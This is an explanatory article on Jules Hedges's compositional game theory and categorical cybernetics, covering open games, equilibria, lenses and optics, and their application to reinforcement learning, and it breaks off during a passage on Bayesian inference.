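# Jules Hedges, open games and categorical cybernetics as a formal theory of agency

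## Jules Hedges, the research programme and the game theory behind it

Compositional game theory is an area of mathematics and theoretical computer science that builds models of strategic agents, such as rival firms or bidders in an auction, from smaller parts, much as programmers build large systems. Jules Hedges, a mathematician and computer scientist, developed the approach from the mid-2010s with Neil Ghani, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn. Its basic unit is the open game, a piece of a game with inputs and outputs that connect it to other pieces. Hedges and others later applied the same mathematics to learning and control, and called the wider field categorical cybernetics.

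They wanted compositionality, which means that one can describe a whole from its parts and how the parts join. Game theorists normally specify a whole game at once. The normal form, a standard format, is a table with one entry for every combination of moves. Two players with two moves each need four entries. Twenty such players need more than a million, each holding twenty payoffs, and adding a twenty-first player doubles the number of entries. In a talk summary for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, Hedges called the traditional formats "unsuitable for anything larger than toy problems" and offered models that are themselves code, with components a modeller can reuse.

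Writing down a large game is easier than solving it. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues introduced open games in *Compositional Game Theory* (2016), where they acknowledged that even approximate solutions are hard to compute in general. They pointed out that the hardness results usually concern games treated as a single block, and hoped that future algorithms could exploit the way a game's pieces fit together.

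### From a thesis to an institute

Open games grew out of two earlier bodies of work. Achim Blumensath and Winschel had described the course of play in pieces, but not the equilibria, or stable outcomes. Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva had a theory of equilibrium relative to an environment, but its games did not combine freely into larger ones. According to Ghani and colleagues, the attempt to merge the two led to the open game. Hedges's doctoral thesis at Queen Mary University of London, *Towards compositional game theory*, dates from 2016. His joint paper with Ghani and colleagues appeared as a preprint the same year and in the proceedings of the conference Logic in Computer Science in 2018. In 2019, *From open learners to open games* linked the construction to a similar account of supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples.

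That link to learning is part of what the name "categorical cybernetics" covers. In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, Hedges traces the term to a 2019 blog post and keeps its definition of cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems". Control theory studies how to steer a system by observing it and adjusting. Hedges says the word "cybernetics" has had a bad reputation in universities since a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s, when its promoters claimed too much, and wants to reclaim it. "Categorical" refers to category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things connect. In Hedges's view, it makes models close to programs and gives researchers a disciplined way to relate models from different fields.

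Hedges joined the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow on 1 September 2020, according to the MSP group's *Older news*. Ghani was already there, and gave newcomers weekly tutorials on open games that month. Capucci (2023), in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, recalls arriving at the same time to start a doctorate and finding Bruno Gavranović already working on a categorical treatment of machine learning. *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (2021), by Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel, proposed a common framework and gave the field its first systematic statement.

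Hedges has since left Strathclyde. The University of Strathclyde's *People* page lists Hedges, as a former Chancellor's Fellow, and Ghani among the MSP group's alumni. The move came during 2025, since the group was still welcoming a new doctoral student of Hedges's on its *Recent MSP publications* page in January of that year. In *Funded PhD positions in MSP Strathclyde, UK* (2025), a discussion among Vikraman Choudhury, John Baez and Hedges, Baez remarked in December that Hedges and two colleagues seemed to have left, "essentially, to work on AI", and that Hedges was still supervising a student. Baez named no new employer, and Hedges replied in the same thread without disputing the remark. Hedges also co-founded two organisations outside the university, the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics (the CyberCat Institute) and the company 20squares.

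By its own account, the CyberCat Institute began in 2022 as an informal network of researchers, which turned its first technology, the Open Game Engine, into a company called 20squares in 2023. The Open Game Engine is software for writing and analysing games. 20squares works mainly on blockchains, where it models economic behaviour and does mechanism design, the design of rules under which self-interested participants produce a result the designer wants. Money from 20squares helped to set up the Institute, which its founders incorporated as a non-profit in 2024. Two more technologies became ventures that year. A pricing engine won an international airline as a client, and a method in quantum cryptography attracted venture capital. The Institute regards such spin-offs as the best demonstration that its mathematics has economic value. They are evidence that customers and investors want particular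 tools, but not that the theory describes agents correctly.

The CyberCat Institute describes itself on its About page as an EU-based non-profit, "neither academic nor startup", with a primary focus on machine learning and economic theory. By July 2026 its front page also stated a broader aim, under the heading "Governance and control for the age of AI", which was still there in August. The institute wants to work out how people can govern systems that learn and decide, and to write the software for doing so, for the benefit of users and humanity at large. The blog posts listed under the heading were mostly about programming languages, the mathematics of two-way processes and economic modelling. An early post proposed research on AI safety, but the heading describes the institute's direction more than its finished work.

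### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma contains most of the game theory that the programme starts from. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Each then receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. Ghani and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first player's number first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
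| --- | --- | --- |
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a player's complete plan. Here it is a single move, because neither player learns anything before choosing. If the second player could see the first player's move before choosing, the second player's strategy would be a rule that assigns a response to each move the first might make. There would be four such strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first player, or do the opposite.

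A player's best response is the move with the highest payoff when the other player's strategy is held fixed. Fixing that strategy reduces the table to a list of payoffs, one for each move. If the second player cooperates, the first gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is the best response in both cases, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for the second player.

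A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. When only one player defects, the other can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated.

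Ghani and colleagues write this as a relation **B** between strategy profiles, where a profile σ lists one strategy for each player. The pair (σ, σ′) belongs to **B** when every player's strategy in σ′ is a best response to what the others do in σ. A Nash equilibrium is a profile that is a best response to itself, so (σ, σ) belongs to **B**. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only best response to every profile, so it is the only equilibrium. Besides the equilibria, **B** includes the best responses to profiles that are not equilibria, and the construction of open games depends on this extra information.

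### Processes that join

Category theory provides the mathematics for assembling things out of parts. A category consists of processes with typed inputs and outputs, and a rule for joining them in sequence. The type determines what can pass through an input or output, such as a number, a price or a move in a game. Genovese's *Compositionality*, a slide presentation for 20squares, uses the example of a process that adds one to a number. Its output can go into a process that doubles numbers, but not into one that expects a word. Joining the adding and doubling processes makes a new process that adds one and then doubles the result.

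A process f from X to Y and a process g from Y to Z combine into g∘f, which runs from X to Z. Every type must have a process that does nothing, and when three processes run in sequence, grouping the first two or the last two must give the same result. In a monoidal category, processes can also run in parallel. If f runs from X to Y and f′ from X′ to Y′, then f⊗f′ takes an X and an X′ and returns a Y and a Y′, and neither process depends on the other's output. Open games are the processes in a *symmetric* monoidal category, which also allows the wires between processes to cross.

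For games, joining pieces in sequence means one interaction follows another, and joining them side by side means players move at the same time. A piece with unconnected ends is an open system that still needs an environment. Once the modeller connects every end, the result is a closed system, which is a game in the ordinary sense.

Composing the course of play is simple, since each piece runs and passes its result to the next. Equilibria are harder to compose, but games are compositional in a useful sense only if there is also a rule for working out the equilibria of the whole from information about the pieces.

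### Why equilibria resist being composed

There is no obvious reason for such a rule to exist, as Ghani and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute the difficulty to emergent effects, in which the behaviour of a whole is not a simple function of the behaviour of its parts.

Their main example is again the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player maximises their own payoff and both defect. If a single agent made both choices and collected both payoffs, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to it, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2, so it would cooperate on both sides. An agent who cared more than twice as much about one player's payoff as about the other's would prefer one-sided defection. But no agent whose satisfaction rises with both payoffs would choose mutual defection, because mutual cooperation gives each player more. Two maximisers together therefore need not behave like one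 maximiser. A theory that allowed only maximisers as parts could not treat such a pair as a part, so Ghani and colleagues argue that a compositional theory may have to allow parts that maximise nothing.

Other small games show that one cannot predict even how many equilibria a game has from a description of each player in isolation. In the following three games, the players are the same two maximisers with two moves each, and only the rule that turns their moves into payoffs changes. If both receive 1 for making the same choice and 0 otherwise, as when two people try to meet in a city without having agreed on a place, there are two equilibria, one for each meeting point. If the first player receives 1 for a match and the second receives 1 for a mismatch, the game is matching pennies, and no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium, because the second player wants to switch whenever the choices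 match and the first wants to switch whenever they differ. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, there is exactly one equilibrium.

Repetition causes similar trouble. Suppose the same two players play infinitely many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. The first player to defect gains 1 in that round, getting 3 instead of 2, but loses 1 in every later round. If players value a payoff in the next round at least half as much as one now, defecting brings no net gain, and cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game although it is not one of the single round. Ghani and colleagues left infinitely repeated games to further work, along with mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. Their founding result covers simultaneous and sequential games with definite moves. Researchers have since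 extended it, for instance to Bayesian games, in which players lack some of the relevant information. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) notes this in a short account that calls the existence of a compositional approach remarkable.

The equilibria of each piece of a game change with whatever the piece connects to, so listing them is not enough to determine the equilibria of the whole game. An open game instead specifies a best response relation for every possible context. A context consists of what has already happened and the payoff each possible move would bring.

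## How open games are built and combined

A context lets a piece of a game have best responses before anyone has settled what the rest of the game is. To make this exact, Ghani and colleagues describe the boundary of a piece with four sets. X contains what the players in the piece may observe, and Y the moves they may make. R contains the payoffs those moves may bring, and S the values that the piece may hand back to whatever came before it. They write an open game with this boundary as G : (X, S) → (Y, R). It has four components:

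- a set Σ of strategy profiles
- a play function P : Σ × X → Y
- a coplay function C : Σ × X × R → S
- a best response function B, which takes a context (x, k), where x is in X and k is a function from Y to R, and returns a relation B(x, k) on Σ

The play function takes a strategy profile and an observation and returns the resulting move. In a context, x is the past and k is the payoff function. As before, (σ, σ′) belongs to the relation when σ′ is a best response to σ, and the equilibria are the profiles that are best responses to themselves, but the relation and the equilibria now depend on the context.

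The coplay function computes coutility, the value an open game passes back to the pieces that came before it. Ghani and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a friend money to buy champagne. The friend sees the money, deals with a shop and comes back with a bottle. The bottle is coutility for the friend's piece of the game and utility for the person who paid. Utility and coutility don't have to be numbers, and nobody has to maximise them. In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges (2018) described coplay as "a formal trick to obtain compositionality", and its purpose becomes clear only when one game follows another.

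Play and coplay together form a lens, a pair of functions in which one carries information forward and the other carries a response back. Lenses come from database theory, where the forward function extracts part of a database and the backward function applies an edit of that part to the whole. A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of a function X → Y and a function X × R → S. Fixing the strategy profile turns P and C into such a pair. An open game is therefore a family of lenses, one for each profile, together with a best response relation for each context.

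### A single decision

The basic piece with a player in it is a decision, in which one agent observes an element of X and chooses an element of Y. Its type is (X, 1) → (Y, ℝ), where ℝ is the set of real numbers and 1 is a set with a single element, so that no information passes back. A strategy is a function σ from X to Y, which gives a move for every possible observation. The play function applies σ to x. The pair (σ, σ′) belongs to B(x, k) exactly when

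σ′(x) ∈ arg max k,

where arg max k is the set of moves with the highest payoff under k. The old strategy σ does not appear in the condition, because there is no other player for σ′ to respond to. The condition also places no restriction on what σ′ does at observations other than x.

Maximisation enters only through arg max, which a modeller can replace with another selection function. A selection function δ takes a payoff function k and returns the set of acceptable moves. Replacing arg max k with δ(k) models an agent with some other goal, and R need not contain numbers. In an example from Ghani and colleagues, two players each receive the other's choice as their outcome. The selection function fix(k) = {y : y = k(y)} accepts moves that agree with the other player's, and its opposite accepts moves that differ. If both players use fix, the equilibria are those of two people trying to meet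 in a city. If one uses fix and the other uses its opposite, the game is matching pennies.

### Side-by-side play and the prisoner's dilemma

Two open games G₁ and G₂ placed side by side form the open game G₁ ⊗ G₂. Its strategy profiles are pairs (σ₁, σ₂), and play and coplay work on each half separately. Best responses take more care, because each player's payoff may depend on what happens in the other game. The context of the whole consists of a pair of observations (x₁, x₂) and a function k from pairs of moves to pairs of payoffs. Holding the other game's strategy fixed gives each game a payoff function of its own:

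k₁(y₁) = the first component of k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, x₂))

k₂(y₂) = the second component of k(P₁(σ₁, x₁), y₂)

The profile (σ₁′, σ₂′) is a best response to (σ₁, σ₂) when σ₁′ is a best response to σ₁ in the context (x₁, k₁) and σ₂′ is a best response to σ₂ in the context (x₂, k₂).

In the prisoner's dilemma, each game is a single decision with nothing to observe and two moves, C (cooperate) and D (defect), and k is the payoff table. If the second player's strategy is C, then k₁(C) = 2 and k₁(D) = 3. If it is D, then k₁(C) = 0 and k₁(D) = 1. Either way, arg max k₁ contains only D, and the same holds for the second player. The best response to every profile is therefore (D, D), so the two decisions and the rule for combining them yield mutual defection.

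Ghani and colleagues state the general result as a theorem about n decisions made side by side. Let q be any function that assigns n payoffs to each combination of moves. In the context given by q, the combined open game has the same best response relation as the ordinary simultaneous game with payoffs q, so its equilibria are that game's Nash equilibria in definite moves. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, writes the two-player case as Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax.

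So far the context has supplied the payoff table. A modeller can also build it into the game, using pieces that contain no players. One such piece applies the function q. Another, the counit, turns a value flowing forward into the payoff of an earlier player. String diagrams show the result as boxes joined by wires, with observations and moves running from left to right and payoffs from right to left. In the diagram of the prisoner's dilemma, two decision boxes send their moves into q, and the two wires that leave q bend back to the players. Wires may not bend the other way, because no piece turns a future payoff into a present observation. *Game Petri Nets* (2026), which presents a framework for systems of many games, treats the composition of open games as a description of how information flows inside a single game.

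### Sequential play and a market entry game

Suppose G₁ : (X, S) → (Y, R) comes before G₂ : (Y, R) → (Z, Q). The moves of G₁ are then the observations of G₂, and the coutility of G₂ is the utility of G₁. Take a profile (σ₁, σ₂) and a context (x, k) for the whole. The later game has the context (P₁(σ₁, x), k): its observation is whatever the earlier game has produced. The earlier game keeps the observation x, but its payoff function is

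k′(y) = C₂(σ₂, y, k(P₂(σ₂, y))).

The formula is easiest to follow from the inside out. The earlier game makes the move y, and the later game responds according to σ₂. The function k gives the payoff for that response, and the later game's coplay function converts that payoff into the value returned to the earlier game.

A market entry game illustrates the formula. An entrant either stays out of a market (Out) or enters it (In). The incumbent sees the entrant's choice and, if the entrant comes in, either starts a price war (Fight) or shares the market (Accommodate). The payoffs, with the entrant's first, are (0, 2) for Out, (−1, −1) for In followed by Fight, and (1, 1) for In followed by Accommodate.

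Plain sequential composition hides the first move from everything except the second game, so a payoff function placed at the end would have only the incumbent's response to work with. Ghani and colleagues therefore copy the first move. One copy goes to the incumbent as an observation, and the other goes on to the payoff function q. The incumbent's piece turns a first move x into the pair (x, σ₂(x)), and when the payoffs (r₁, r₂) come back, it passes r₁ to the entrant as coutility. The formula for k′ then reduces to

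k′(x) = q₁(x, σ₂(x)),

where q₁ is the entrant's payoff. This is what each of the entrant's moves would bring, given the incumbent's strategy.

In this simple format the incumbent also needs a response to Out, but that response does not affect the payoffs. The table shows what each firm compares under the remaining combinations.

| Profile | Entrant's payoff from Out / In | Incumbent's payoff from Fight / Accommodate, at the state reached | Equilibrium? |
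| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out, Fight if In | 0 / −1 | 2 / 2 | Yes |
| Out, Accommodate if In | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 | No |
| In, Fight if In | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | No |
| In, Accommodate if In | 0 / 1 | −1 / 1 | Yes |

In the first profile, (Out, Fight if In), the incumbent threatens to fight if the entrant enters. If the entrant believes the threat, Out is the best response, because entering would bring −1 and staying out brings 0. The rule tests the incumbent's decision only at the state that play actually reaches, which is Out, and there both responses leave the incumbent with 2. The profile therefore passes even though the threat is not credible, since fighting after In would bring the incumbent −1 instead of 1.

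The composition rule is correct here, since classical game theory also counts this profile as a Nash equilibrium. Ghani and colleagues also prove that the copying construction reproduces the classical best response relation for any number of players who move in turn. In the online discussion *subgame perfect equilibrium for open games*, Piedeleu (2021) asked what sequential composition contributes if the equilibria are the same as for players who choose simultaneously. Hedges replied that it lets the second player's strategy depend on the first player's move.

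The equilibria are those of a simultaneous game in which the second player picks a complete rule for responding, but a player who observes nothing has no such rules to pick from. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium in definite moves when the players choose simultaneously. If the second player sees the first player's choice, "always do the opposite" is an equilibrium strategy, whatever the first player does.

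### Ruling out empty threats

A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats by requiring the strategies to be in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that the players avoid. Hedges told Piedeleu that it was "kind of embarrassing" how difficult this had been to capture, but that the problem was by then more or less solved. In *Morphisms of open games*, an earlier version of the 2018 paper, Hedges (2017) traced the difficulty to the composition rules. Under those rules, the players in each piece act as though they know the strategies in the other pieces, which is the reasoning behind Nash equilibrium. An earlier attempt to change the rule for sequential play had failed because the new rule was incompatible with side-by-side play.

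Hedges's solution keeps the rules unchanged and adds states. A state of an open game is a strategy profile σ together with a payoff function k, such that σ is an equilibrium in the context (x, k) for every x. If σ₂ is a state of the later game for k, and σ₁ is a state of the earlier game for the resulting payoff function k′, then (σ₁, σ₂) is a state of the two games in sequence. This generalizes backward induction, the method of solving a game from its end. Hedges proved that the Nash equilibria of a sequential game correspond to the states of the whole game, and that the subgame perfect equilibria correspond to the states that can be built from states of the individual decisions.

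In the market entry game, (Out, Fight if In) is a state of the whole game, because nothing precedes it and there is only one x to test. It does not break down into states of the two decisions, because a state of the incumbent's decision must be a best response to In as well as to Out, which requires Accommodate after In. The entrant then compares a payoff of 0 from staying out with 1 from entering, and enters.

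In Hedges's own, slightly richer market entry game, both firms choose simultaneously after entry. An "external choice" operator lets the first move determine which game comes next, so the model needs no dummy response to Out. Only one of the game's three Nash equilibria, the one with entry and mutual accommodation, can be assembled from states of the parts. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) instead builds the stricter test into the game. Its conditioning operator turns a game into one whose strategies specify a response to every possible earlier move, and a strategy is an equilibrium only if all those responses are equilibria. Hedges's version has the advantage that a modeller can describe a game first and choose between the two kinds of equilibrium afterwards.

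### What composes and what does not

States are much less useful for simultaneous play. Hedges pointed out that combining a state of one decision with a state of another, side by side, gives equilibria only for games without strategic interaction, where each player's payoff depends on their own move alone. The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is a state of the pair of decisions, but it can't be built by combining a state of each.

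In both cases, composition combines the pieces' best response relations, which are defined relative to a context. To work out the relation for a whole game in one context, a modeller has to know how each piece responds in many contexts, since the strategies in the other pieces determine which one applies. A list of equilibria for each piece in isolation would not be enough. For example, the entrant's best response is Out if the incumbent would fight and In if the incumbent would accommodate, so the entrant's decision has no equilibrium until the incumbent's strategy is fixed. Ghani's 2025 paper uses a variant that records only the equilibria in each context, without the other best responses. The same composition rule works there, so the dependence on context is the essential part.

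This lets us check a given profile piece by piece, but it does not find an equilibrium. Each piece's context depends on the strategies in the others, so someone still has to propose a profile before the formulas apply. Hedges acknowledged a common complaint that a string diagram of a game contains no information about equilibria on its own, and that working them out by hand is tedious and error-prone.

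### Chance and private information

The original open games had no randomness, and every player knew all the relevant facts. In *Bayesian open games*, Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019) called these "severe limitations" for economics, where firms face uncertain demand and a used-car dealer knows more about the car than the buyer does.

Lenses no longer compose properly if their functions return probability distributions. When two lenses run in sequence, the backward pass recalculates the move that the first lens made on the forward pass. If that move is random, the second calculation may give a different result. Bolt and colleagues therefore used a kind of optic, a generalised lens with a memory. Its forward part returns a value for the memory along with the move, and its backward part reads that value instead of recalculating the move.

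Contexts also had to change because, with three games side by side, the context of one could depend on how the modeller grouped them. One grouping lost the correlation between what the other two observed. The new context contains a set Θ of unobserved facts, a joint probability distribution over Θ and the observations X, and a payoff function that may depend on both Θ and the move. An agent observes x, updates the probabilities of the unobserved facts by Bayes' rule, and chooses whatever maximises the expected payoff. In one of the paper's examples, an employer knows that an applicant is talented with probability 1/10. If only talented applicants went to university, an employer who saw a degree would raise that probability to 1. Agents start with correct probabilities, as in classical Bayesian games, so the new definition does not cover agents who are mistaken about the odds.

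### Near misses

In the 2018 definition, a profile is not an equilibrium in a given context if a player can gain by deviating, however small the gain. Ghani's 2025 paper defines a choice as approximately optimal for a payoff function k if it is exactly optimal for some payoff function that differs from k by at most ε anywhere. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating. With ε = ½, raising the payoff for cooperating by ½ and lowering the payoff for defecting by ½ makes the two equal, so all four profiles count as approximate equilibria, including mutual cooperation. For any smaller ε, only mutual defection does.

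When games with finitely many moves are played side by side, approximating each one and then combining them gives exactly the approximate equilibria of the whole, a result that surprised Ghani. When games are played in sequence, every approximate equilibrium of the whole is an equilibrium of the approximated pieces. Ghani thought the converse unlikely to be provable, because the altered payoff function that justifies a choice in the first game need not come from any altered payoff function for the whole. Ghani also had to require that coplay functions not magnify differences between the payoffs they pass back, since small errors could otherwise grow from one stage to the next.

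### Losing count of the players

The last difficulty in making open games into a category is grouping. The way three games in sequence are grouped must not matter in a category, but the two groupings give technically different strategy sets, (Σ₁ × Σ₂) × Σ₃ and Σ₁ × (Σ₂ × Σ₃). Ghani and colleagues therefore treat two open games as equal if their strategy profiles match one to one in a way that preserves play, coplay and best responses.

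They point out an odd consequence of this. The complete prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs built in, has four profiles, and (D, D) is the only best response to each of them. A game in which a single player chooses 1, 2, 3 or 4 and receives that number as a payoff also has four profiles, and 4 is the only best response to each. The two games count as equal if (D, D) is matched with 4 and the other profiles are matched in any order, so the comparison ignores the number of players and the conflict between them.

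Ghani and colleagues regard this as a side effect of the equivalence relation, which a bicategory or a double category would avoid. These richer structures record how games correspond without declaring them equal. Hedges constructed the double category in *Morphisms of open games*. The two games are then distinct but still isomorphic, because nothing in the definition of an open game identifies its players. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) describes the lack of a notion of player as a weakness and adds such a notion. It uses this to define operators for choosing between games, then uses those operators to translate games in tree form into open games with the same equilibria.

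## From games to learning agents: categorical cybernetics and its software

The original definition of an open game does not identify the players. In *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*, Capucci and colleagues separated the game from its players. Their processes exchange information with an environment at the sides, as open games do, and with a controller at the top. The controller can be a player choosing a strategy or a learning algorithm choosing the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

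### Players and learning algorithms as controllers

A parametrised optic is an optic with an extra input through which a controller sets its behaviour, and an extra output that returns feedback to the controller. In the simplest case, without chance, it consists of two functions:

- forward: W × X → Y
- backward: W × X × R → F × S

X, Y, R and S form the boundary with the environment, as in an open game. W contains the settings available to the controller, and F contains the feedback. In a game these are strategies and payoffs, while in a neural network they are weights and signals about how the weights should change.

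For example, a network with a single weight multiplies its input by that weight. If the weight is 3 and the input is 2, the output is 6. If the correct answer is 4, the environment sends back the error, 2. The backward function multiplies the error by the input and sends the result, 4, to the controller, because a small increase in the weight raises the output by twice as much. It also multiplies the error by the weight and sends the result, 6, back to whatever produced the input, which may be another layer of the network. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then replaces the weight w with w − αg, where g is the feedback to the controller and α is a step size. With α = 0.1, the new weight is 2.6 and the next output is 5.2, which is closer to 4.

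A player in a game occupies the same position. The player supplies a strategy from above and receives a payoff, and a selection function such as arg max determines which strategies are acceptable. The goal is no longer part of the decision, so a modeller can change what the player wants without changing the game. Capucci and colleagues proved that a parametrised optic with a selection function determines an open game. The converse does not hold, because an open game does not record who its agents are or what rewards they pursue.

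The separation also allows one player to control several decisions, which the original open games handled badly because every decision came with its own agent. For example, a single agent who makes both choices in the prisoner's dilemma will cooperate. To represent this agent, a modeller draws one arg max above the two decisions and connects it to them through a component that adds their payoffs. The addition can be read as part of the game, which then gives an ordinary maximiser the total, or equivalently as part of the player, who then cares about the sum of the two payoffs.

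A generative adversarial network is an example from machine learning. It contains a generator, which produces artificial images, and a discriminator, which gives an image a higher score the less it resembles a real one. Both networks receive feedback from an artificial image's score, but the generator uses gradient descent to lower it and the discriminator uses gradient ascent to raise it. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for artificial images and once for real ones. A copying piece gives both appearances the same weights and adds up their feedback, which makes them a single player.

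The parallel between players and learning algorithms was incomplete in 2021. Gradient descent produces new weights, whereas arg max only tests whether a strategy is acceptable. Capucci and colleagues also admitted that their drawings of selection functions as controllers were informal. In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, Capucci (2023) concluded that these games "have no agents" by the 2021 definition, because an agent should be a process attached at the top, but the players were only labels there.

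Capucci's fix sends whole payoff functions, instead of single payoffs, backwards through the game. Each player receives a function showing the payoff each of their strategies would bring if the other players kept theirs, and returns the set of strategies they would be willing to switch to. A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium when every player's current strategy is already in that player's set. Players and gradient descent then both turn feedback into proposed changes.

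### A Bellman update as a round trip

Reinforcement learning methods use rewards from an environment to improve a program's behaviour. The usual model has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy π chooses an action in each state. A value function V estimates the total future reward from each state, multiplying each reward by a fraction β for every step of delay.

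The Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, improves such an estimate by looking one step ahead:

V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV(f(x, π(x))),

where U gives the reward and f gives the next state. Suppose the policy's action in state x earns a reward of 2 and leads to a state that V values at 10, and β is 0.9. As an optic, the update has a forward and a backward pass:

1. On the forward pass, the policy chooses the action and the rule f produces the next state. The optic stores the original state and the action in its memory.
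2. V turns the next state into the number 10, which starts the backward pass.
3. On the backward pass, the optic multiplies 10 by 0.9 and adds the reward it looks up from its memory. The new value of x is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

This is the rule for two games in sequence. V acts as the payoff function at the end, and 11 is the coutility that the later stage would pass back to an earlier one. Placing another copy of the optic in front performs another update. If the action led back to x, the estimates would run 10, 11, 11.9, 12.71 and approach 20, the true value of receiving 2 at every step. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error.

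Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, proved that this correspondence holds in general for a fixed policy, whether or not the transitions are random. They illustrated it with movement on a grid, a pendulum balanced on a cart, and a household deciding how much to save. They relied on existing textbooks for the guarantee that repeated updates reach the right answer, and did not know whether it could be derived from the structure of optics.

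Learning a good policy requires a second operation, policy improvement, which replaces each action with the one that looks best under the current values. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto later concluded, in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024), that no optic yields this operation in the way that an optic yields the value update. Composition therefore accounts for only the value-update half of the classical algorithm, and policy improvement must be added separately. Joining processes in sequence also divides time into steps, so neither this construction nor open games can directly represent a chase in which both sides move continuously.

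### Which learning algorithms fit

The 2024 paper extends the construction to programs that are not given the rules of their environment and must learn from samples. A controller at the top stores what the program has learned, an acting part in the middle uses it to choose actions, and the environment responds. Many of the algorithms differ mainly in the target they move an estimate towards. In the table, the program has just earned a reward of 2 and β is again 0.9. Its estimated value is 10 for the action it takes next and 12 for the best available next action.

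| Method | What the target uses | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic programming | A complete model of the environment, with no samples | The expected value after one step |
| Monte Carlo | The rewards from a whole recorded run | The discounted sum of those rewards |
| SARSA | The reward and the estimate for the action taken next | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |
| Q-learning | The reward and the estimate for the best next action | 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 |

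The program then moves its old estimate part of the way to the target. Deep Q-networks use the same target as Q-learning but store the estimates in a neural network trained by gradient descent. Actor-critic methods train one network to act and another to estimate values. The framework also includes bandit problems, in which an action brings a reward but does not affect later states, and learning from a fixed set of recorded data, in which the program's actions do not affect the environment. SARSA's diagram has one controller above two successive decisions, the same arrangement that let one player make both choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

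Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto regard this coverage as strong evidence that the approach is natural. The coverage is evidence that a single notation can describe existing algorithms, but the paper does not use the notation to derive a better algorithm. The paper also defines the general class of Bellman updates only by example and covers one learner at a time, although Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto expect the methods to suit several learners.

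*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, July 2026) offers an assessment from outside the programme. It identifies three conditions that make a Bellman equation possible: a summary of the past must be enough to predict the next step, the total return must build up from step to step, and the method of weighing uncertain outcomes must be compatible with both. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto weigh outcomes by expected value, whereas the 2026 framework also covers cautious agents who plan for the worst case.

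Rosas and colleagues discuss Hedges's work in some detail and call the categorical literature, which includes approaches besides optics, "in principle, the natural mathematical home" for their results. But they presented their framework without category theory, partly so that researchers in control and reinforcement learning could read it, and left a categorical version to future work. Their assessment supports the claim that category theory fits the subject more than it supports the claim that researchers need it, since they obtained their results in elementary terms.

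### What counts as an agent

These constructions imply that an agent is whatever sets the parameters of a process in response to feedback from it. This definition includes both a firm that chooses prices and a one-line rule that adjusts weights, and it does not require beliefs, consciousness or even a goal of maximising something. In a diagram of a neural network being trained, gradient descent is in the agent's position and the network is the process it controls.

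A different diagram can put the agent elsewhere. The 2024 paper uses "agent" for the acting part between the learner and the environment, and "model" for the controller above it. This is consistent with a remark by Capucci and colleagues that agency comes from how someone models a system and is not a fact about the system alone. One can therefore use the theory to represent a system as an agent, but not to determine whether a machine contains one.

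The modeller still has to supply the agent's boundary, goal and options. The boundary determines which decisions a single controller makes. In the prisoner's dilemma, this choice alone changed the answer from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Capucci showed that there is a standard way to split a coalition into separate players, by fixing the others' strategies in each player's payoff function, but no standard way to form one, because the members would first have to agree on how to share the payoffs. The goal is stated as a selection function or an update rule, and the options as a set of possible settings. If the modeller leaves out an option that the real system has, the mathematics does not correct the omission.

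### Where learning resists composition

In the CyberCat Institute post *Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent* (2024), Hedges proposes a limit on how far learning can work piece by piece. The post is unsigned, but its author claims to have co-written a paper by Dylan Braithwaite, Hedges and Toby Smithe, and is neither Braithwaite nor Smithe.

The argument starts from Bayesian inference, which works backwards from an observation to its probable causes. Suppose an engine fault affects the engine's temperature, and the temperature affects a warning light. A mechanic who sees the light can infer the probable temperature, and from that the probable fault. Smithe (2021) proved in *Compositional Active Inference I* that one can reverse a chain of uncertain processes by reversing each link in turn, provided each link has the right prior, or initial belief. The mechanic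 gets the prior for temperature by working forwards from an initial belief about faults. The formula for reversing the chain closely resembles the chain rule used to pass errors back through the layers of a neural network.

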